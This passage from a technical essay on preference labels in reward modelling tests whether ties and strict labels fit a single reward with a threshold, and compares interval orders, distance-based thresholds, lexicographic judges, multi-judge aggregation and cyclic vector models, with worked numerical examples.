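A recount would cover only labels from language models. To test whether human labels satisfy the conditions, one person would have to judge all six pairs among four responses to the same prompt, with a tie option worded as "neither is noticeably better". Splitting the pairs among people, as the SAGE study did, would make disagreement between them look like intransitivity.

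The forbidden patterns need three or four ties and two or three strict labels, so a pilot should pick sets of responses in which about half the pairs tie. Responses far apart in quality would produce only strict labels, and nearly identical ones would produce only ties. Some sets should differ in degree only, like the vaccine explanations with their missing clarifications. Others should differ in kind, for example with one response more accurate and another better written, because a single scale of quality is least plausible there.

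Each judge also needs to compare each pair several times, with the order alternating and earlier answers hidden. If a judge has only two possible answers and gives the more common one 80% of the time, two verdicts agree 68% of the time, which matches the retest. One verdict per pair then gets all six labels right in 26% of sets, the majority of three verdicts in 52%, and the majority of nine in 89%. Nine verdicts on each of six pairs make 54 judgements per set. The SAGE annotators took 10.4 minutes over each hard comparison. At that speed one set would take more than nine hours, so the responses would have to be short.

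Some violations will remain by chance, so the study has to compare its count with the number expected from noise. Suppose four responses are equally good, and a judge gives one verdict per pair, declaring a tie half the time and otherwise picking a side at random. The two-pairs pattern and the chain-and-outsider pattern then each appear in 4.7% of sets. If the judge ties only 18% of the time, one or the other appears in 1.2% of sets. The study would need roughly 300 sets to distinguish a true rate of 5% from a chance rate of 2%.

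Real differences in utility make accidental violations less likely. For example, if four responses have utilities of 1.8, 1.2, 0.6 and 0 and the threshold is 1, one wrong verdict can produce the two-pairs pattern only by turning the comparison between the best and worst responses into a tie. A judge is least likely to make that mistake, so an excess of the pattern would be hard to attribute to a noisy threshold.

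If only the chain-and-outsider pattern is too common, each response may need its own threshold, which gives what Davis-Stober and colleagues call an interval order. If the two-pairs pattern is also too common, separate thresholds won't be enough.

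## Labels that one reward and one threshold cannot fit

One reward per response and one threshold can reproduce any labels that form a semiorder, so intransitive ties alone don't justify abandoning a single reward. A developer needs a richer model only when the labels violate the semiorder conditions more often than noise would explain. Which model to use depends on what causes the violations, and the type of violation gives some evidence of the cause.

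### Responses that are hard to judge

The chain-and-outsider pattern (3+1) can arise when a judge compares four answers to a question about drug interactions. Three of them, a, b and c, are short and plainly written, and the judge prefers a to b and b to c. The fourth, d, is so dense and technical that the judge can't tell whether it is excellent or mediocre, and so declares it tied with each of the other three.

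The obvious repair is to give d a wider margin of uncertainty. Let each response have a reward u and a margin m, with

x ≻ y if and only if u(x) − u(y) > m(x) + m(y).

Each response now occupies an interval from u − m to u + m, and x beats y when x's whole interval lies above y's. If every margin is δ/2, this is the old rule with threshold δ. If the margins can differ, the labels form an interval order. A finite, fully compared set of labels is an interval order if and only if its strict labels are transitive and it contains no two-pairs pattern. Davis-Stober and colleagues credit Peter Fishburn (1970) and Boris Mirkin (1972) with finding this condition independently.

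The intervals are easy to find. Without the two-pairs pattern, one of any two responses beats everything that the other beats, so we can list the different sets of beaten responses from smallest to largest and number them from 0. The lower end of x's interval is the number of the set that x beats. The upper end is one less than the number of the smallest set containing x, or the highest number if nothing beats x. Here the sets are the empty set (0), {c} (1) and {b, c} (2), which gives

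a = [2, 2], b = [1, 1], c = [0, 0], d = [0, 2].

With the second number, the model needs an extra output and the labels no longer determine a full hidden order. Comparisons with a put d above b, but comparisons with c put b above d. Anyone who needs a single reward for optimisation has to decide how to order b and d some other way. Using the lower end of each interval as the reward puts d level with c, while the upper end puts it level with a. The lower end is the cautious choice, but it penalises a response for being hard to judge, even if the response is excellent.

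### Responses that are good in different ways

Philosophers use small improvements to argue that one option can be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another. He and Natenzon, in *Moderate Utility*, trace the example to the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen in 1958 and retell a version attributed to Leonard Savage. A child can't choose between a bicycle and a pony. The same bicycle with a bell is better than the one without, but the child still can't choose between it and the pony. If the first bicycle and the pony had been equal in value, the child would have preferred the bicycle with the bell to the pony. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) uses the same test to identify incommensurable options.

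The test rules out exact equality but not a threshold, because the child's labels form the same pattern as the vaccine labels.

Improving both options gives a stronger test. Suppose the prompt asks for a retirement poem, and the judge can't choose between a funny poem a and a touching poem b. Let a+ be the funny poem with a bad rhyme fixed, and b+ the touching poem with a clumsy line fixed. The judge prefers each repaired poem to its original (a+ ≻ a and b+ ≻ b) but still can't choose between either funny version and either touching version, so all four cross-comparisons are ties. This is the two-pairs pattern (2+2), so one scale with one shared threshold can't produce these labels. Giving each poem its own margin doesn't help, since interval orders exclude the same pattern.

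One fix is to use two rewards, say for humour and warmth, and to prefer x to y when x is noticeably better on one and at least as good on the other. With a threshold of 1, scores of (3, 0) for a, (5, 0) for a+, (0, 3) for b and (0, 5) for b+ reproduce the labels.

If the rule ignores losses too small to notice, those losses can add up. For example, three poems could have funniness and warmth scores of (2.4, 0), (1.2, 0.8) and (0, 1.6). Each is noticeably funnier than the next and not noticeably less warm, so the first beats the second and the second beats the third. But the first is noticeably less warm than the third, so those two tie. No single threshold can produce this chain with tied ends.

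A tie button combines "I see no difference" with "I see large differences that I can't weigh", and it would help to know which one the judge meant. The button therefore only partly answers the objection in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) that alignment data generally forces judges to state a preference and gives them no way to call two options incomparable. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) treats "incomparable" as a separate kind of feedback. Its model takes the difference between two options on each objective and measures how far these differences are from being equal to one another. This distance is 0 for advantages of 2 and 2, and 2.83 for 2 and −2, so incomparability becomes more likely when the objectives conflict.

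### When difficulty depends on the pair

A second repair for the poems keeps a single reward. He and Natenzon study a model that Henry Halff proposed in 1976, in which

P(x ≻ y) = F( (u(x) − u(y)) / D(x, y) ).

F is increasing, with F(−t) = 1 − F(t), and D measures how different the two options are. D must be a distance metric, so the distance from x to z is at most the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z. The more different two options are, the closer the probability of choosing either one is to 1/2.

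They prove that choice frequencies on a finite set fit this model if and only if they satisfy moderate transitivity. If x beats y and y beats z at least half the time, x must beat z more often than the smaller of those two frequencies, unless all three frequencies are equal. For example, if the two frequencies are 60% and 80%, x must beat z more than 60% of the time, while strong stochastic transitivity would require at least 80%. The main step in proving that the model implies moderate transitivity is to compare the ratios of utility gap to distance. The utility gap from x to z is the sum of the gaps from x to y and from y to z, and the distance from x to z is at most the sum of the corresponding distances, so the ratio for x and z is at least the smaller of the other two ratios.

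Choices in experiments often violate the strong condition in this way. In a 1969 study by Amos Tversky and Edward Russo, prison inmates tried to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others of equal area. The inmates chose it 85% of the time over the one with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time over the one with a different shape.

The model also has a version for consistent judges who declare ties:

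x ≻ y if and only if u(x) − u(y) > D(x, y).

Strict preferences in such labels are always transitive. If x ≻ y ≻ z, the gap from x to z exceeds D(x, y) + D(y, z), which is at least D(x, z), so x ≻ z. Conversely, any finite set of labels with transitive strict preferences can be represented this way. One construction ranks the n responses in any order that agrees with the strict labels and sets u to each response's position from the bottom. If g is the gap between two positions, distances of g(n − 1)/n for strict pairs and (g + 1)(n − 1)/n for ties reproduce every label and satisfy the triangle inequality.

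This completes a series of models that all keep one reward per response and differ only in what sets the threshold.

| What sets the threshold | Condition on the labels | Labellings of 4 items that fit (of 729) |
|---|---|---|
| One number for all pairs | Semiorder | 183 |
| A margin for each response | Interval order | 207 |
| A distance between responses | Strict labels are transitive | 219 |
| Any number for each pair | No strict cycle | 543 |

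Each step loses some information about tied responses. In a semiorder, comparisons with third items can rank two tied responses. For the four poems, any ranking with a+ above a and b+ above b is consistent with the strict preferences, so both funny versions could rank above both touching ones, or below them. A reward model trained on these labels will still rank the poems in some order, and optimisation will favour whatever it ranks higher.

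### Judges who decide on one quality first

Even the last row of the table excludes strict cycles. Tversky described a simple rule, the lexicographic semiorder, that can lead one consistent judge to produce them. The judge compares two options on the most important quality and picks the better one if the difference is noticeable. Otherwise the judge moves on to the next quality.

*Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* gives an example with two qualities, each with a threshold of 1. Call them accuracy and style:

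| Response | Accuracy | Style |
|---|---|---|
| a | −0.6 | 2 |
| b | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0.6 | −2 |

Neighbouring responses differ by only 0.6 in accuracy, which is too little for the judge to notice, so the judge chooses by style and a ≻ b ≻ c. But c is 1.2 more accurate than a, which the judge does notice, so c ≻ a. No single reward can represent this cycle, although the judge's preferences would form an ordinary semiorder if they depended on accuracy alone or style alone.

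The paper's method, LORI, learns a reward and a threshold for each quality from noisy choices. The paper says that each win in the cycle has a probability above 50% at its chosen noise level, but its formula gives 48%, 48% and 55%, with the rest split between losses and ties. Each win is still more likely than the matching loss, so the cycle remains.

In a simulated cancer treatment problem, the first goal was to keep the average white blood cell count above five and the second was to shrink the tumour. LORI predicted 92.4% of held-out preferences, compared with 89.1% for a single reward. The simulation generated its preferences from a lexicographic rule, so the result shows that LORI can recover such a rule, but not that clinicians follow one.

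A second test used about 2.5 million comparisons derived from US liver allocation in 2019. A single reward trades patients' need against the expected benefit of a transplant at a constant rate, with one day of need worth about 1.6 days of benefit. Under LORI, however, no benefit could outweigh a difference in need of more than about 65 days. This fits the actual procedure, which offers organs by medical urgency and then lets clinicians decline them. A single reward would have hidden this threshold, which was informative about how people made decisions.

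### Several judges

Preference datasets usually combine labels from many judges. Suppose first that the judges all share one utility but have different thresholds. If x's utility is 0.8 higher than y's, every judge with a threshold below 0.8 prefers x and the others call a tie. The share preferring x depends only on the utility gap and never falls as the gap grows. So the relation "at least 30% of judges prefer x to y" is a semiorder, as is the relation for any other cut-off above zero.

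This works only if the same judges, or a representative sample of them, label every pair. Let a and c have utility 0.8 and b and d have utility 0. If a judge with a threshold of 0.5 labels a against b and c against d, and a judge with a threshold of 1 labels the other pairs, the dataset contains a two-pairs pattern. A model with a separate threshold for each judge can fit these labels with one reward per response.

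When judges have different utilities, their majority preferences can form a cycle even if each judge is consistent. If one judge ranks three responses a, b, c, another b, c, a, and a third c, a, b, then two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the reward fitted to such data depends on which pairs the developer sampled. Bradley–Terry training gives all three responses equal rewards if the three pairs are equally represented. If the data includes only the a–b and b–c pairs, it gives a, b and c rewards of 1.39, 0.69 and 0, so a appears to be the clear winner.

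*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward with a small set of weighted reward functions. The weighted share of functions that score x higher should match the share of annotators who prefer x. In the example, three equally weighted rewards, one per judge, match every vote. The paper proves that 1/ε reward functions, up to a constant factor, can bring the average squared error down to ε, regardless of the number of annotators. The votes don't identify the underlying groups, because different mixtures of rankings can produce the same shares. The method also assumes that no reward function produces a tie, so each function would need its own threshold to represent labels with just-noticeable differences.

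Another option is to keep the votes and give up on choosing a single best response. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes maximal lotteries, which are probability distributions over responses that spread probability across a cycle. Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to language models by treating alignment as a game between two models, won by the one whose response judges prefer.

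For the three judges above, the Nash solution gives each response a probability of one third. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) observes that a judge who keeps drawing responses from this solution needs three draws on average to get their favourite. A system that always moves to the response most judges prefer to the current one needs two on average.

### Noticeable differences as a common unit

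To combine judges with different utilities into one reward, a developer has to decide how much each judge's utility counts. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, defend a rule that the economist Francis Edgeworth suggested in 1881, which is to divide each person's utility by that person's just-noticeable difference and add the results. If x is three noticeable steps better than y for one judge and one step worse for the other, x's total is two steps higher than y's.

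Their argument rests on an axiom called Consistency, which says that when a change affects only one person, society should prefer it exactly when that person does. So society should be indifferent when the person can't notice the change, and one noticeable step for anyone counts as one noticeable step for society. They prove that, given some continuity and richness conditions, this leads to the weighted sum, at least for allocations that differ by whole numbers of steps for each person.

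Argenziano and Gilboa themselves raise an objection to the rule. When a connoisseur and a less discerning person share an ordinary wine and an exquisite one, the rule gives the exquisite wine to the connoisseur because the connoisseur notices more differences between the two, even though that taste may have come from being rich. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that the other person could also learn to appreciate wine, and that a model covering several periods would count the later benefits. Applied to preference labels, the rule gives extra weight to fussy judges. Someone who notices every misplaced comma sees more steps between two responses than someone who doesn't, but may not be a better guide to quality. Dropping ties has a similar but cruder effect, because judges who notice more differences keep more of their labels.

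Unnoticeable losses are another problem. Yew-Kwang Ng's 1975 argument for the same weights relies on a principle under which it would be right to take one cent from someone who doesn't notice if doing so gives someone else a noticeable benefit. Argenziano and Gilboa find this deceptive. Their axiom doesn't require it, because it covers only changes that leave everyone else's goods unchanged.

That restriction also limits what the theorem implies for reward models. In the theorem's economy, each person has a separate bundle of goods, so one person's bundle can change while the others stay the same. But all judges of an AI response read the same text, so improving it for one changes it for everyone. Consistency therefore doesn't apply, and a developer who uses these weights needs another argument for them.

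### Models that can represent cycles

If strict cycles are common and splitting the data by judge doesn't remove them, a developer can score pairs instead of single responses. A network that reads both responses together can represent any pattern of preferences, but *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that the computation grows with the square of the number of candidates. For example, sixteen responses make 120 pairs.

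Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid most of this cost by giving each response a vector. In the simplest case response i gets two numbers, pᵢ and qᵢ, and the log-odds that i beats j are

s(i, j) = pᵢqⱼ − qᵢpⱼ.

If every q is 1, this is pᵢ − pⱼ, the Bradley–Terry model with reward p. If three responses have unit vectors 120 degrees apart, they form a cycle in which each beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, or a probability of 70%. With enough pairs of numbers per response, the model can represent any set of pairwise log-odds. Sixteen responses still need only 16 runs of the network, followed by arithmetic that takes little compute.

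The vector model reached 100% accuracy on each of four datasets constructed to contain cycles, while the Bradley–Terry model scored between 50.0% and 62.9%. A single reward can't get more than two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so it could score at most 67%. The test pairs were new, but their responses also appeared in the training data, so the result shows that the vector model can store cycles but is weaker evidence that it can predict them for new responses.

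The evidence that ordinary preference data requires this flexibility is weaker. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the best vector model improved on Bradley–Terry by 7.4 points with a 2-billion-parameter network but by only 1.3 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Zhang and colleagues also trained language models against both kinds of score. In all twelve matched comparisons on the AlpacaEval benchmark, training against the vector model produced longer answers and a higher raw win rate, but after correcting for length, its win rate was lower in ten of the twelve.

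### Several orderings inside one judge

A single language model can behave like a group of judges. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) had seven open-weight models compare 50 items in each of four tasks. The models chose the funnier joke, the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should hit. The study presented every pair in both orders and with four wordings of the prompt, and did not allow ties.

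Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, which assumes that the judge draws one of several rankings for each comparison and chooses by it, with some chance of answering at random. When they held out a fifth of the pairs at a time, the mixture predicted the missing choices at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and the moral dilemmas. Some of the rankings reflected confusion about facts. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one.

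They write that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, and they treat violations as evidence against any single ordering. The first claim is true under their narrow definition, in which every item has a fixed score plus independent noise from the same distribution. It is false under economists' definition, which allows any probability distribution over rankings. In the standard counterexample, given by He and Natenzon, the three rankings from the voting cycle are equally likely. Each item then beats the next two thirds of the time, which violates even weak transitivity. The mixtures that Chawla and colleagues fit are also random utility models under this wider definition.

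A violation of strong transitivity rules out one score with identical, independent noise, but not a single ranking. The rectangle experiment produced violations even though area gives a single correct order. A response that is harder to judge can also cause a violation, because its noise is larger. In the paper's results, violations were statistically significant for every model and task after the prompt and order were fixed, yet the fitted mixture reduced to a single ranking in 8 of the 28 cases. Majority cycles are much better evidence for several orderings, and the paper reports at least one. GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

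The models had no tie option, so these results say nothing about whether ties are transitive.

### Measuring the distance from a single reward

Koriyama and Liang measure how far pairwise preferences are from any single reward. Let U(x, y) be a number for how strongly judges prefer y to x, with U(y, x) = −U(x, y). Their measure is the smallest possible worst-case error when reward differences stand in for U:

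smallest value, over all rewards r, of the largest |U(x, y) − (r(y) − r(x))|.

The measure is zero if U is the log-odds from a Bradley–Terry model. In general, it is at least a third of the triangle defect and at most the full defect, which is the largest value of |U(x, y) + U(y, z) + U(z, x)| over all triples. For the voting cycle, each log-odds is ln 2, or 0.69, so the defect is 2.08 and the measure is at least 0.69. Equal rewards achieve this lower bound, so no reward does better than predicting a 50% chance for every pair.

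Koriyama and Liang show that when the measure is small, Nash learning and their own method give nearly the same language model as ordinary RLHF with each response's average preference score as its reward. A developer could therefore use the measure to decide whether a pairwise method is worth the extra effort.

The measure doesn't test for a threshold representation, though, because it can be above zero for labels that one reward and one threshold reproduce perfectly. The vaccine labels are an example. If each tie has a U of 0 and the strict preference has a U of 0.5, the triangle defect is 0.5, and the best rewards, spaced a sixth apart, miss every value by a sixth. A developer should run the threshold test on the labels themselves before treating a nonzero value as a reason to switch to a pairwise model.
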